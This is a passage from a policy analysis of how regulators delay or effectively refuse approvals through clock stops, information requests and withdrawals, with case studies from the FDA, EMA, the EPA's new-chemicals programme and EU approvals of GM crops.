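The improvement has not lasted. For fiscal year 2024, the FDA met its 90-day goal for 99% of 510(k)s but missed its total-time goal, averaging 139 days against a target of 124. The year before, it had narrowly met the goal, averaging 127 days against a target of 128. Most of the increase comes from a change in how the average is calculated. For 2023, the FDA left out every submission with a hold of more than 180 days, and then the slowest 5% of the rest. For 2024, it left out only the slowest 2% and the fastest 2%. Without any exclusions, the averages in the quarterly update are 141 days for 2023 and 144 for 2024, about the same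 as the 140 days that caused the complaints in 2010.

The goal for fiscal year 2025 is 112 days, but the average so far is 141. The 98 submissions still undecided are by definition slow, so the FDA will almost certainly miss the goal. MedTech Dive reports that the draft agreement for 2028 to 2032 resets the goal to 128 days and lowers it to 112 by the end.

The FDA can lose revenue if it misses the goal because makers are slow to answer. Under the current agreement, it may collect extra fees if it meets four goals together, two of them for total time. For fiscal year 2023, it met three and missed the total-time goal for high-risk devices, which took 302 days on average against a goal of 290. The NRC's new fee caps avoid this problem by including an exception for failures by the applicant.

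### Complete response letters

For new drugs, by contrast, an information request does not stop the review clock. The FDA aims to act on a standard application within ten months and a priority one within six. It can extend the goal date by three months if the company submits major new data, but otherwise the reviewers have to reach some conclusion by then.

The FDA can conclude a review without either approving or refusing a product. For the biological products it reviews alongside devices, the agency counts an application as acted on when it sends a complete action letter, which either approves the product or details what is wrong with it. Drug reviews work the same way. A letter that details problems is called a complete response letter. It ends the round of review without approval, usually says what the company would have to do to win approval, and counts as meeting the deadline.

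The company can then resubmit, withdraw, or ask for a hearing. If it resubmits with only small changes, such as new labelling, the FDA aims to respond within two months. For other resubmissions, it aims to respond within six. If the company does nothing for a year, the FDA may treat the application as withdrawn. Nostrum, which makes generic asthma tablets, argued that the complete response letter it received was a refusal, but the D.C. Circuit disagreed.

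Many of the drugs are eventually approved. In a 2014 *JAMA* paper, Leonard Sacks and colleagues at the FDA followed 302 applications that companies submitted between 2000 and 2012 for drugs with new active ingredients. The FDA approved half of them in the first round. Of the 151 that failed, it later approved 71, or 47%, after a median delay of 435 days. Some of the later applications could still have been approved after the study ended, so the true share is probably somewhat higher.

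For decades only the company saw the letter, unless it published the letter or the FDA later approved the drug and released the file. Investors and patients had to rely on the company's press release. In the *BMJ* in 2015, Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA compared 61 letters from 2008 to 2013 with the companies' press releases. The letters contained 687 statements about deficiencies, and the press releases matched 93 of them, or 14%. For 11 letters, the company issued no press release. The FDA asked for a new clinical trial in 32 letters, and in 13 of those cases the company did not disclose the request. Seven letters reported more deaths among patients who took the drug, and only one company mentioned this.

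In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters, relying on the 2015 study for its claim that companies leave out most of its concerns. These letters revealed less than their number suggests, because they all concerned products that the FDA had since approved and many were already in its approval files. The 89 letters it added in September were more informative because they covered products it had not approved. The FDA also promised in September to release new letters soon after sending them.

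Publishing complete response letters makes it harder for a company to describe a demand for a new trial as a request for clarification. It also lets outsiders read what the FDA asked for and judge whether anyone could have supplied it. That is hard to do with a device hold, because the public sees only the number of days.

### Novavax in 2025

Novavax, a vaccine company in Maryland, had applied for a full licence for its COVID-19 vaccine, which had been on sale in the United States since 2022 under an emergency authorisation. The FDA's goal date for a decision was 1 April 2025, but the agency issued neither an approval nor a complete response letter that day. Novavax said on 2 April that it had answered all of the agency's information requests and believed its application was ready for approval. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Sara Brenner, a senior FDA official, had intervened in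 the review.

On 23 April Novavax announced that the FDA had sent it a new information request, asking it to commit to producing more clinical data after approval. Martin Makary, the FDA's new commissioner, argued publicly that the vaccine, which the company updates for new variants, was a new product and that a trial of the 2021 version was not enough. The FDA had allowed earlier updates of COVID-19 vaccines without new trials of whether they prevented disease.

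The FDA approved Novavax's vaccine on 16 May, 45 days late. The emergency authorisation had covered everyone aged 12 and over, but Novavax had to accept a licence that covered only people aged 65 and over, and those aged 12 to 64 with a condition that put them at high risk. The company also agreed to run a placebo-controlled trial in people aged 50 to 64 without such a condition. The approval triggered a $175 million payment from its partner Sanofi.

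The FDA caused this delay, and no new finding about the vaccine explains why the question came after the deadline. The agency had new leaders with a different view of COVID-19 vaccines. The FDA asked Novavax for a promise rather than data, and the company could give one easily enough, so the request was not a de facto refusal but something closer to a negotiation in which the FDA could wait.

The effect of the waiting is less clear. Novavax badly wanted the Sanofi payment, but it could keep selling under the emergency authorisation. Four days after the approval, Makary and Vinay Prasad, the head of the FDA's vaccine centre, announced similar limits for COVID-19 vaccines in general, so the FDA would probably have imposed the narrower licence on Novavax even without the delay. The delay did give the FDA time to settle that policy before acting, and it faced no legal penalty for missing the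 date.

### Approvals just before the deadline

A deadline that reviewers cannot pause may instead lead them to approve a drug they still have doubts about. Daniel Carpenter, whose model of a cautious regulator appears earlier, tested this with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn in a 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. After Congress introduced user fees and review deadlines for drugs in 1992, approvals began to bunch in the last two months before the deadline. The researchers compared what happened to these drugs once they were on sale with what happened to drugs the FDA approved at any other time.

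| Later problem | Odds for drugs approved just before the deadline, relative to others | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New black-box warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Maker discontinued at least one dosage form | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The intervals are very wide because few drugs run into such trouble, so a handful of mistakes in the data could change the result. Clark Nardinelli and colleagues at the FDA wrote to the journal that the researchers had made mistakes about some of the drugs, and that they found no statistically significant difference after correcting the data. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected their data but stood by their conclusion.

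In a 2012 paper in the *American Journal of Political Science*, he and other colleagues again found that approvals clustered before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems afterwards. This time they counted safety alerts as well as withdrawals and severe warnings. Using records from the FDA's advisory committees, they suggested that deadlines cut short the discussion at the end of a review.

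Difficult drugs take longer to review, so they could end up near the deadline and cause more trouble later even if nobody had rushed. But drugs approved after the deadline took longer still, and they were in the comparison group, which had fewer problems. This makes difficulty alone a weaker explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the FDA may miss a deadline for reasons unrelated to safety. The bunching of approvals near the deadline is well established, while the link to safety is plausible but rests on a small number of bad outcomes.

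These studies covered drugs, where a reviewer who has doubts in the last week before the deadline must approve the drug, send a complete response letter or miss the date. A device reviewer with the same doubts can usually stop the clock and ask for more information. If haste does explain the safety problems, holds prevent some bad approvals, and abolishing them to speed up reviews would probably let some through. The NRC's planned 18-month limit for reactors looks more like the drug deadline, since the NRC has no automatic clock stop.

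## The European Medicines Agency's clock stops and withdrawn applications

The European Medicines Agency stops the review clock for new medicines, as the FDA does for devices, but normally only twice. Its scientific committee then has to give an opinion. A company that expects a negative opinion can withdraw its application first, and most failed applications end that way. The company cannot sell the medicine until the European Commission authorises it.

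### From application to decision

The committee consists of experts from the national medicines agencies. Two of its members, the rapporteurs, each lead a team that assesses the file separately, and their colleagues then check both reports. By day 120 the committee agrees on a single list of questions and the clock stops. EMA generally gives the company up to three months to answer. By day 180 the committee usually has a second list, of "outstanding issues", and the clock stops again, for about a month. If the committee still has major objections, it can ask the company to defend the application in person. The committee gives its opinion by day 210, and the Commission then has 67 days to take the legal decision.

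EMA's *Time allowed for applicants to respond to questions and issues raised* (2009) lets companies request up to three extra months to answer the first list of questions and, in exceptional circumstances, one extra month for the second. The company must give a scientific reason, and the committee must agree. The table counts a month as 30 days and shows the timetable with and without these extensions.

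| Step | Calendar day, standard stops | Calendar day, longest stops normally allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| List of questions, clock stops | 120 | 120 |
| Answers arrive, clock restarts | 210 | 300 |
| List of outstanding issues, clock stops | 270 | 360 |
| Answers arrive, clock restarts | 300 | 420 |
| Committee's opinion | 330 | 450 |
| Commission's decision, at the latest | 397 | 517 |

According to EMA's *Key figures in 2025*, the average that year was 421 days.

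The 2009 rules normally allow a third stop only if EMA needs an inspection or outside experts. A committee still unhappy after the second set of answers therefore has to say yes or no, and can't just send more questions as the FDA can with a device. A company can't hold up the process by staying silent either. In answer to a question at a 2024 workshop, EMA (2024) said the review would continue to a negative opinion if EMA refused an extension and the answers did not come.

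### Who makes the stops longer

EMA's *Key achievements in 2025* puts the average clock stop that year at 159 days, down 46 from the 2022 peak of about 205. The drug industry trade publication Pink Sheet reported in *EMA Tightens Clock-Stop Rules To Address Impact On Drug Approval Timelines* that the 2022 average was longer than the average assessment. The two standard stops total about 120 days and the longest ones about 240, so the average company in 2022 used most of the extra time the rules allow.

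Figures for earlier years come from *European priority review vouchers for neglected disease product development*, which calculated them from EMA data for standard reviews. EMA itself calculated the figures from 2022 onwards and may have counted slightly differently.

| Year | Average clock stop, days |
| --- | --- |
| 2015 | 134 |
| 2016 | 146 |
| 2017 | 172 |
| 2018 | 180 |
| 2019 | 168 |
| 2020 | 160 |
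| 2021 | 154 |
| 2022 | 205 |
| 2024 | 182 |
| 2025 | 159 |

Citeline's *EMA Says No To Extending Clock-Stops For Immature Marketing Applications* reports that EMA blames companies for filing very early trial results and expecting to add the rest during a long clock stop. Companies have a motive to file early because they plan their filings for the whole world at once. Industry representatives at the 2024 workshop said that a new medicine reaches EMA, on average, less than a month after it reaches the FDA. But a file that is good enough for one agency may not satisfy the other. One company told the workshop that the FDA would accept a trial with no comparison group, while EMA's committee wanted a randomised trial. That company postponed its European filing three times. Another company could have filed anyway and hoped to finish the work while the clock was stopped.

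From 2015 to 2021, the average clock stop was 43 days in accelerated assessments and 159 days in standard ones. An application tends to lose its accelerated status if the company needs more time, so slow applications are often counted as standard. The difference is therefore weak evidence that a typical company could answer much sooner if it wanted to.

In 2024 EMA told companies that it would no longer extend clock stops for immature applications. It also told them to plan for stops of three months and one month, and not to send substantial results from new studies unless its committee had asked for them. Most of this was already in the 2009 rules, and the committee had to agree to every extension, so EMA shares the blame for the long stops.

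Some companies disliked the change. One workshop participant argued that less flexibility about scientific uncertainty would make Europe less competitive. EMA answered that it had no problem with scientific uncertainty, but that "it should not lead to procedural uncertainty". Cancer trials are hard to schedule because many of them report only when a set number of patients have relapsed or died, and nobody can know that date in advance. EMA accepted the difficulty but thought companies planned around their best-case scenarios.

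The stricter policy seems to have shortened clock stops, at least at first. In October, EMA (2025) reported that company "clock stop extensions" had averaged 150 days in the first half of 2025, down from 182 in 2024. These figures must cover whole stops, since the longest extensions normally allowed add up to only four months. Some of the early gain was lost in the second half of the year, as the full-year average was 159 days, which implies about 168 days in the second half if the two halves had similar numbers of applications.

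The total time from the start of a review to the Commission's decision also fell, but only from 434 days to 421. Some companies may be filing later with fuller data, in which case patients gain less than these figures suggest. Companies have not stopped applying, since EMA received 29 applications for new medicines in the first half of 2025 and 30 a year earlier. But those totals don't show whether companies are filing later than they would have before.

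Agencies can also lengthen a clock stop themselves. Sweden's medicines agency acknowledged at the workshop that it occasionally restarts the clock late because it has trouble planning its staff. The company has then answered everything and is waiting for the agency, but those days don't count as the agency's time. This happens in a separate procedure that national agencies run without EMA's committee, but it is still a reason not to assume that the company caused every day of a clock stop.

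### How much slower is Europe than the United States?

European reviews have long taken more time than American ones. In a 2023 paper in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, a group led by Kerstin Vokinger and Miquel Serra-Burriel studied how much of the difference comes from clock stops. Pink Sheet's *Watching The Clock Stop* describes the study in detail. The researchers examined drugs that Europe and the United States approved between 2011 and 2020, and their main analysis covered 241 drugs that the FDA, EMA and the Swiss agency had all approved.

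The EMA was on average 29% slower than the FDA when clock stops were counted and 6% slower when they were excluded. The researchers concluded that the gap comes from the design of the two systems rather than from slower reviewers.

That is broadly convincing, but the 6% figure slightly favours EMA. The FDA's clock for drugs does not stop, so its review times include work by the company that the researchers subtracted from EMA's. On the other hand, 66% of the FDA's approvals in the sample had used at least one expedited route, compared with 21% of EMA's, which one would expect to put the FDA much further ahead. The researchers also found that clock stops explained about 74% of the variation in total review time, though a strong relationship is less surprising because the stops are part of the total.

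The sample is also of limited use for studying refusal by delay because it contains only drugs that succeeded. If a company spent eight months on its answers and then gave up, its drug is not in the sample.

The researchers suggested that EMA could shorten its clock stops by giving companies more help before they apply, because American applicants typically meet the FDA first and hear what problems to expect. EMA offers such meetings, but it admitted at the workshop that it sometimes struggles to hold them early enough, even with rapporteurs in place six months before the filing.

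### Withdrawing before a negative opinion

By the second list of questions, a company usually has a good idea of its chances of approval. If the committee then calls the company in for an oral explanation, the committee probably still has major objections. Members may also take an informal "trend vote" and tell the company the result. The company can then wait for the formal opinion or withdraw its application.

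EMA's *Human medicines in 2025* (2026) counts 104 positive opinions, 7 negative ones and 22 withdrawn applications, though EMA's later annual report counts 20 withdrawn medicines. There were about three withdrawals for every negative opinion, almost exactly the ratio for American 510(k) devices. According to EMA, the data in most of the withdrawn applications were not good enough to support an authorisation.

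Withdrawals made up about a sixth of the outcomes, but the risk of withdrawal is probably higher for a new medicine. Almost half of the positive opinions went to generics and biosimilars, which are copies or close copies of medicines already on sale. Biosimilar applications rarely fail. EMA has approved 165 of the 181 it has assessed since 2005.

A company has good reasons to withdraw its application before EMA issues a negative opinion. Regulators in some other countries rely on EMA's conclusions, so a negative opinion can hurt the drug's chances there too. Withdrawing also lets the company say that it plans to collect more data, which is often true.

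A company that withdraws its application gives up the right to a re-examination. After a negative opinion, a company has 15 days to request one. New rapporteurs then review the disputed points using the same data, which takes up to 60 active days. In 2025 the committee gave a negative opinion on Rezurock, a treatment for a dangerous complication of transplants, and in January 2026, after a re-examination, it reversed that opinion. If the company had withdrawn before the first opinion, it would have had to submit a new application.

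### Roctavian, withdrawn and approved

Roctavian is a gene therapy for severe haemophilia A, an inherited disorder in which the blood lacks a clotting protein. A single infusion gives liver cells a working copy of the missing gene. BioMarin, the Californian company that makes Roctavian, applied to EMA in November 2019 with three years of results from a small early trial and interim results from its main trial. EMA now tells companies not to submit applications of this kind.

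The main scientific question was how long the effect would last, since levels of the clotting protein had fallen over time in the early trial. BioMarin reported that the EMA wanted a full year of results from everyone in the main trial. The company did not have them yet, and it withdrew its application in November 2020. Three months earlier, the FDA had sent BioMarin a complete response letter asking for two years of results from the same trial.

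BioMarin announced the one-year results, from 134 men, in January 2021. It filed a new application that June, the committee gave a positive opinion a year later, and the Commission granted a conditional authorisation in August 2022. As a condition, BioMarin must keep reporting on how patients do. The FDA approved the treatment in June 2023.

The first application ended in a de facto refusal, but EMA does well on the three tests. BioMarin could meet the request, and had already planned to, and the answer changed the outcome. The product stayed the same, but the delay produced better evidence about it.

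The withdrawal also delayed the medicine. The results arrived about two months after BioMarin withdrew, but authorisation came 21 months after the withdrawal, partly because the company had to prepare a new application and go through a new review. A long clock stop might have got the medicine to patients sooner, but reviewers would have had to stand by for results that could have turned out badly, and other companies would have learned to file early too. Under its stricter policy since 2024, EMA accepts some delays like BioMarin's to avoid these problems.

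### Is it a hidden refusal?

In Europe, a withdrawal is mostly a refusal that the public can see. A 2004 EU regulation requires a company that withdraws its application before EMA's opinion to give EMA its reasons. EMA must publish them with any assessment report, after removing commercial secrets. It also posts a plain-language summary of how far the review had got, what concerns remained and what its provisional view was. If a company cites strategic reasons, anyone can compare that explanation with EMA's account.

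A provisional view is not a decision, so a company that withdraws has no opinion to send for re-examination and no refusal to challenge in court. This is a weak ground for complaint, however, since the company chose to withdraw and could have insisted on a ruling. Anavex, a small American company, insisted on one for an Alzheimer's drug in 2025. It announced in November that the trend vote had gone against it, stayed in the process, and received one of that year's seven negative opinions.

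A refusal is easier to hide before the company has applied. Companies tell EMA about seven months ahead when they intend to file, but only 30% to 40% of applications arrive on the promised date, and some never arrive. Companies gave the workshop many reasons, including failed trials, mergers and the fact that regulators sometimes ask for additional studies during the preparatory talks. Such a request has the same effect as a question at day 120, but no clock is running, the rules don't limit the number of rounds, and EMA has no assessment report to publish if the company drops its plans. These cases might be rare, since EMA's figures don't separate them from the failed trials and mergers.

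Since January 2025, EMA has charged a fee whenever a company moves its filing date more than 60 days from the original, whatever the reason. When one participant asked whether the company would still pay if the regulators had suggested the delay, EMA said it would. Unlike the NRC's new fee caps, EMA's fee does not depend on who caused the delay.

### The new medicines law

The European Union has just rewritten these rules. Parliament gave its final approval on 25 November 2026, and the texts appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 3 December. According to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), from EPTRI, a research network for children's medicines, the new rules enter into force on 23 December, but most apply only from December 2028. Applications arriving now still get the 210-day assessment.

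The new law will cut the limit on assessment time by 30 days, to 180. EMA links the shorter time to a simpler structure of two scientific committees for human medicines instead of five. The Commission's original 2023 proposal would also have cut its own decision time from 67 days to 46. EMA had already cut the average clock stop by 46 days between 2022 and 2025 without a new law, by enforcing a guideline from 2009.

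The law also lets EMA offer a phased review for some important medicines, such as those for unmet medical needs or public health emergencies. The company sends complete parts of the file as they become ready, and EMA can suspend or cancel the review if the data turn out to be too immature. This gives a few companies an official way to finish their files during the review, as others have been doing through long clock stops.

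Other applicants will face a stricter check at the start. EMA will have 20 days to decide whether an application is complete and free of "critical deficiencies" that could prevent an assessment. If it is not, EMA will set a deadline for the missing material, which it can extend once. A company that misses the deadline will be treated as having withdrawn its application. If EMA refuses to accept the application after seeing the company's answers, it must explain why.

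This should spare both sides some long and hopeless reviews. It may also make failed applications in Europe harder for outsiders to see, because EMA will have no scientific assessment to publish for an application that lapses in the first weeks.

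## New chemicals at the Environmental Protection Agency, where no answer meant permission

The regulators in the earlier cases could keep a product off the market by withholding a decision. For almost forty years, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could not do that with new industrial chemicals, such as solvents and additives. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976, a company had to notify the EPA at least 90 days before it started making a new chemical. If the agency did not act within that period, the company could go ahead, as drug companies could before 1962. The EPA still got many companies to wait or give up. In 2016, Congress required companies to wait for the EPA's decision, and the agency has missed most of its deadlines since.

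### Notices with little data

A notice described the chemical, how the company would make and use it, and how many workers might come into contact with it. The company had to send any safety test results it already had, but it did not have to run new tests. The EPA estimated that only about 15% of notices included health or safety test data, according to *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. Tests could take more than a year, and some cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

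EPA scientists filled the gap by predicting each new chemical's properties from those of similar molecules that had been tested. In 1993 the EPA and the European Union checked such predictions against test results for 144 chemicals. The EPA's predictions were right 93% of the time for biodegradation but only 63% of the time for vapour pressure, which affects how much of a chemical people inhale.

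GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994) describes a silicon compound that the EPA let a company go ahead with in 1990 because it expected little exposure. The next year a second company sent a notice for the same chemical, this time with test results. They showed a vapour pressure 100 times the EPA's prediction, and the agency proposed restrictions. So EPA staff often had good reason to want tests, whatever else they hoped to gain by asking.

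### How the EPA stopped the clock

The EPA screened every notice and dropped most of them from review early. If it had a concern, it told the company before the 90 days ran out, and it might ask for tests or say that it was considering restrictions. The company could then ask to suspend the review clock for a set period while it ran the tests, negotiated, or decided whether to give up. Under the rules in EPA (2013), the company could "voluntarily suspend" the clock if the agency agreed, so on paper the company was requesting its own delay. At the end of September 1983, 79 reviews were on hold while companies finished tests or decided whether to withdraw, according to GAO's *Assessment of New Chemical Regulation Under the Toxic Substances Control Act*.

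The EPA could also extend a review by up to 90 days in total without the company's consent. But it had to publish its reasons, and the company could challenge the extension in court. Suspensions required no published reasons and had no overall time limit, so they were more convenient for the agency.

Many of these reviews ended in a consent order, which let the company make the chemical under agreed conditions. Workers might have to wear protective clothing, for example, or the company might have to run tests once production reached a certain volume. In other cases the EPA allowed the use described in the notice but required a new notice for any significant new use. Other companies withdrew their notices.

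Some companies instead changed their plans, or at least their descriptions of them. When the EPA told one company that its chemical might harm aquatic life, the company described a new manufacturing process that would cut releases into water by 90 percent. Another said its chemical would have a narrower use and its equipment would prevent releases. The EPA then had no grounds to act in either case. These may have been real improvements, but the estimates in a notice did not bind the company after the review unless the EPA issued a separate rule.

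### The threat behind the request

A company that refused to suspend the clock risked an order under section 5(e) of the law. The EPA could use this section if it had too little information to evaluate a chemical and either the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk" or the company planned large volumes with substantial exposure. The agency could not order the company to run tests at this stage, but it could propose to ban the chemical until the results existed.

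The EPA could justify such an order fairly easily but had trouble imposing it. Under the pre-reform law, set out in the U.S. Code's *Manufacturing and processing notices* (2011), the agency had to propose the order at least 45 days before the review period ended. The company then had 30 days to object, and a sufficiently specific objection stopped the order from taking effect. The EPA then had to ask a federal court for an injunction, unless the objection persuaded it to drop the order.

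| Step | Ordinary review | Review with the full extension |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last day for the EPA to propose an order | 45 | 135 |
| Last day for the company to object to an order proposed that day | 75 | 165 |
| Review period ends | 90 | 180 |

If the agency used all its time, it could therefore have 15 days left to go to court, although a judge could issue a temporary ban while the case continued. Staff who first noticed a problem on day 60 could no longer propose an order without an extension or the company's cooperation.

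But a company that fought the order was also in a weak position. The judge had to grant the injunction if the information was insufficient and the chemical might present an unreasonable risk. A company that had run no tests would have struggled to argue that the information was sufficient, and it would have had to pay lawyers to defend a product that might never sell. A suspension let both sides avoid court, which each had reason to do.

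The EPA needed much more evidence to show that a chemical actually presented an unreasonable risk. It made that finding for only four new chemicals, all in 1984. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency, after years of work, had too little evidence for its rule phasing out most products containing asbestos. GAO concluded in 1994 that the law's high standards usually discouraged the EPA from using its powers. The lower standard in section 5(e) made the agency's threats against new chemicals believable.

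### What happened to 40,000 notices

The table combines GAO's 1984 figures with totals from EPA's *Summary of Accomplishments* and *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016*. All three sets start in 1979, when the programme began.

| | To September 1983 | To September 2004 | To June 2016 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notices received | 3,012 | 32,559 | 40,151 |
| Orders restricting a chemical | 132 | 1,280 | 1,729 |
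| New-use rules without an order | 0 | 570 | 1,557 |
| Notices withdrawn as the EPA considered action | 24 | 1,662 | 2,082 |

By 2005, the EPA's reviews had led to some action on more than 3,500 of 32,000 new chemicals, or about 11%, by GAO's count. Withdrawals made up nearly half of these actions. The threat of blocking manufacture also produced most of the test data the EPA got from its reviews. GAO reported in 1994 that the agency had refused to let manufacture begin without further tests for about 2% of the chemicals it had reviewed, and that these chemicals accounted for 80% of the data.

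The number of withdrawals does not show how many chemicals the EPA stopped. The agency describes the notices as "withdrawn in face of action", but GAO, describing nearly the same group, wrote that companies "sometimes" withdrew after hearing that the EPA planned controls. EPA officials told GAO that companies often dropped a chemical when its market was uncertain and the agency asked for tests. Companies also abandoned many chemicals without any pressure. By September 1983 the EPA had imposed no controls on 94% of the chemicals it had reviewed, yet companies had started making only 37% of the chemicals in their notices. A company could also withdraw a notice and submit it again, which started a new 90-day review period.

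Commercial reasons and regulatory pressure are hard to separate, because a request for tests could make a chemical unprofitable. Suppose the tests cost $200,000 and the company expects to sell 10,000 pounds a year at a profit of $2 a pound. Paying for the tests would take ten years of profit. GAO reported in 1984 that about half the chemicals on the EPA's inventory sold less than 10,000 pounds a year. The EPA's request could therefore have the effect of a refusal even if it was reasonable and the company was able to answer it.

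The totals also leave out how long companies waited. GAO wrote in 1994 that the EPA finished nearly all its reviews within the 90 days. Lynn Bergeson, a lawyer whose firm, Bergeson & Campbell, represents chemical companies, said in a recorded discussion that reviews had never really taken 90 days, because companies and the agency kept negotiating extensions. Both statements could be true if GAO did not count the days when the clock was stopped.

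The EPA had much less success with chemicals already on sale. To restrict one of these, it had to show an unreasonable risk, and the company could keep selling in the meantime. By 2005 it had reviewed roughly 1,200 of the 62,000 chemicals in use when the programme began (about 2%), and had restricted only five chemicals or groups of chemicals under its main power. That is about one restriction for every 250 reviews, compared with about one order for every 25 new chemicals. The low standard of proof for new chemicals probably explains much of the difference, though it must also have helped that companies were not yet earning money from them.

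A company that is legally free to proceed may still agree to wait if the regulator can credibly threaten something worse. The EPA could extend the review on its own and then seek a ban on the grounds that nobody knew enough about the chemical. A company has less reason to accept a long delay when the reviewer lacks such powers, as in a purely voluntary review of an AI model.

### The 2016 reform

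In June 2016 Congress amended the law so that a company must wait for the EPA's finding before it starts manufacture. The agency has to choose one of five findings for every notice. If it finds that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, the company can go ahead. The EPA has to impose restrictions or a ban if it makes any of the other four:

- the chemical presents an unreasonable risk;
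- it may present one;
- the information is insufficient;
- the company will make large amounts, with substantial exposure.

Congress also removed the requirement to seek an injunction and the clause that let a company block an order by objecting, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code.

The EPA estimates in *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* that it used to make findings on about 20% of submissions and drop the rest, so the reform increased its workload roughly fivefold. It also had to restart its review of 337 pending notices, according to *Tracking Progress Premanufacture Notices (PMNs)*, a page from the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association.

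| Outcome, June 2016 to 1 April 2025 | Notices | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacture allowed without restrictions | 777 | 34% |
| Manufacture allowed with restrictions | 1,001 | 44% |
| Manufacture barred, at least until tests | 23 | 1% |
| Withdrawn | 466 | 21% |

Companies withdrew twenty notices for every one that the EPA barred. A federal appeals court struck down nine of the 23 bans in March 2024. From fiscal year 2017 to 2024, withdrawals ranged from 13% to 27% of completed cases a year, with no clear trend. These rates probably aren't comparable with the 5% reported before the reform, because that figure included only notices withdrawn while the EPA was considering action, and the newer ones appear to include all withdrawals.

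### Missed deadlines and the backlog

The EPA still has 90 days to decide, or 180 with an extension, but a company can no longer start if the agency is late. GAO found in 2023 that the EPA typically met the 90-day limit less than 10% of the time. In the Bergeson & Campbell discussion, Richard Engler, the firm's director of chemistry, said the clock runs until day 89, when the EPA phones to ask the company to suspend it. He put the average time from notice to signed order at 300 to 400 days.

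Suspensions used to delay the day when a company could start, but now they mainly protect the EPA from missing a deadline. A company gains little by refusing one, since the agency can let the deadline pass anyway or find the information insufficient and issue an order. SOCMA (2023), which represents makers of specialty chemicals, complained that companies had to either keep approving suspensions, often without a good reason from the EPA, or withdraw. It said small businesses suffered most. In December 2024, EPA's *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024) made short suspensions easier to request. A company can now ask for up to 30 days by phone or email, while the old limit for an oral request was 15.

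Unanswered questions now hold up only a small part of the queue. On 1 April 2025 the EPA had 427 notices under review. It was working on 291 of them, another 81 needed the company's signature on an order, and only 55, or 13%, were waiting for information from the company. Companies also add to the work by sending new data after the EPA has finished its first assessment. Between October 2024 and March 2025, 80 of the 258 assessments the agency completed, including those for exemptions, were revisions of earlier ones. SOCMA blames the EPA for relying on cautious default assumptions instead of the data companies provide. But a company that leaves a gap in its notice gives the EPA reason to make such assumptions, and may send the missing data only after it sees the result.

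The backlog has barely changed. The American Chemistry Council counted 446 notices under review in January 2026, of which 409 had passed 90 days and 307 had been open for a year or more. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026) put the total, including requests for exemptions, at 571 on 1 June, down from 584 in January. The EPA's own total in April 2025 was 564. The firm expected the agency to keep missing its deadlines for the rest of 2026.

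The EPA is under pressure to move faster and now offers priority review for chemicals linked to certain data centre projects. Unless it also finds more staff, other applicants will probably wait longer. Faster approvals can also bring lawsuits from people who oppose them. *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that in August 2026 two campaign groups asked a federal appeals court to review the agency's approval of two new chemicals for making semiconductors. Before the reform, the EPA let most chemicals through without making a finding, which left opponents with much less to challenge.

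## The EU's stalled approvals of genetically modified crops

The EPA eventually decides most of its cases, but some applications to grow genetically modified (GM) crops in the European Union have gone more than twenty years without a decision. Pioneer, an American seed company, applied in July 2001 to sell European farmers an insect-resistant maize called 1507. The EU's scientific advisers have repeatedly found no evidence that the maize is likely to do harm, and in 2013 a court ruled that the European Commission had broken the law by holding the application back. The Commission has still neither approved nor refused the application. Farmers may not plant a GM crop in the EU without an approval, so Pioneer cannot sell them the seed.

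### Who decides

A company applies to the authority of one member state, which writes a first risk assessment. If other member states object and talks don't settle the matter, the Commission, the EU's executive, asks the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) for a scientific opinion. The Commission then drafts a decision, and a committee of member states votes on it. To approve or reject the draft, the committee needs a qualified majority, which gives large countries more weight. If neither side has one, the draft goes to a second vote, formerly by ministers in the Council and now by an appeal committee. If that vote is deadlocked too, the Commission decides alone.

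The directive that governs Pioneer's application allows 120 days from the end of the talks to the final decision. The clock stops while the Commission waits for information from the company or for a scientific opinion, though the wait for an opinion may not exceed 90 days.

Nothing happens automatically when the 120 days run out. The Commission can ask EFSA to look again, put off drafting a decision after EFSA has finished its opinion, postpone the first vote, or fail to send the draft on to the second. *Documented Delays in EU Approval of GM Products*, published by ISAAA, an organisation that promotes crop biotechnology, cites a case in which the Commission took 1,452 days to schedule a committee vote that was due within three months.

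### The freeze of 1998 to 2004

The EU approved several GM crops in the 1990s, then stopped in October 1998 without any law or published decision requiring it to. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing GM products. Together they had 30 of the 87 votes in the Council, enough to keep any draft approval from getting the 62 it needed. But they could not reject a draft by themselves, and if the Council deadlocked, the Commission could approve the crop itself. The freeze lasted because the Commission did not take applications to that stage.

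The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2003. American industry groups put their lost exports at about $300 million a year, according to CORDIS, the EU's research news service. The freeze ended in May 2004, before the WTO had ruled. The member states had deadlocked over whether to allow imports of a GM sweetcorn, and the Commission approved them.

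*Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, the US trade representative's history of the case, reports that a WTO panel found an EU moratorium on approvals lasting from June 1999 to at least August 2003. The EU had told the panel that there had never been a moratorium. The panel also found "undue delay" in the approval procedures for 24 of the 27 products it examined. According to InforMEA, a UN information service on environmental treaties, the panel attributed the moratorium to acts or omissions by five member states, the Commission, or both.

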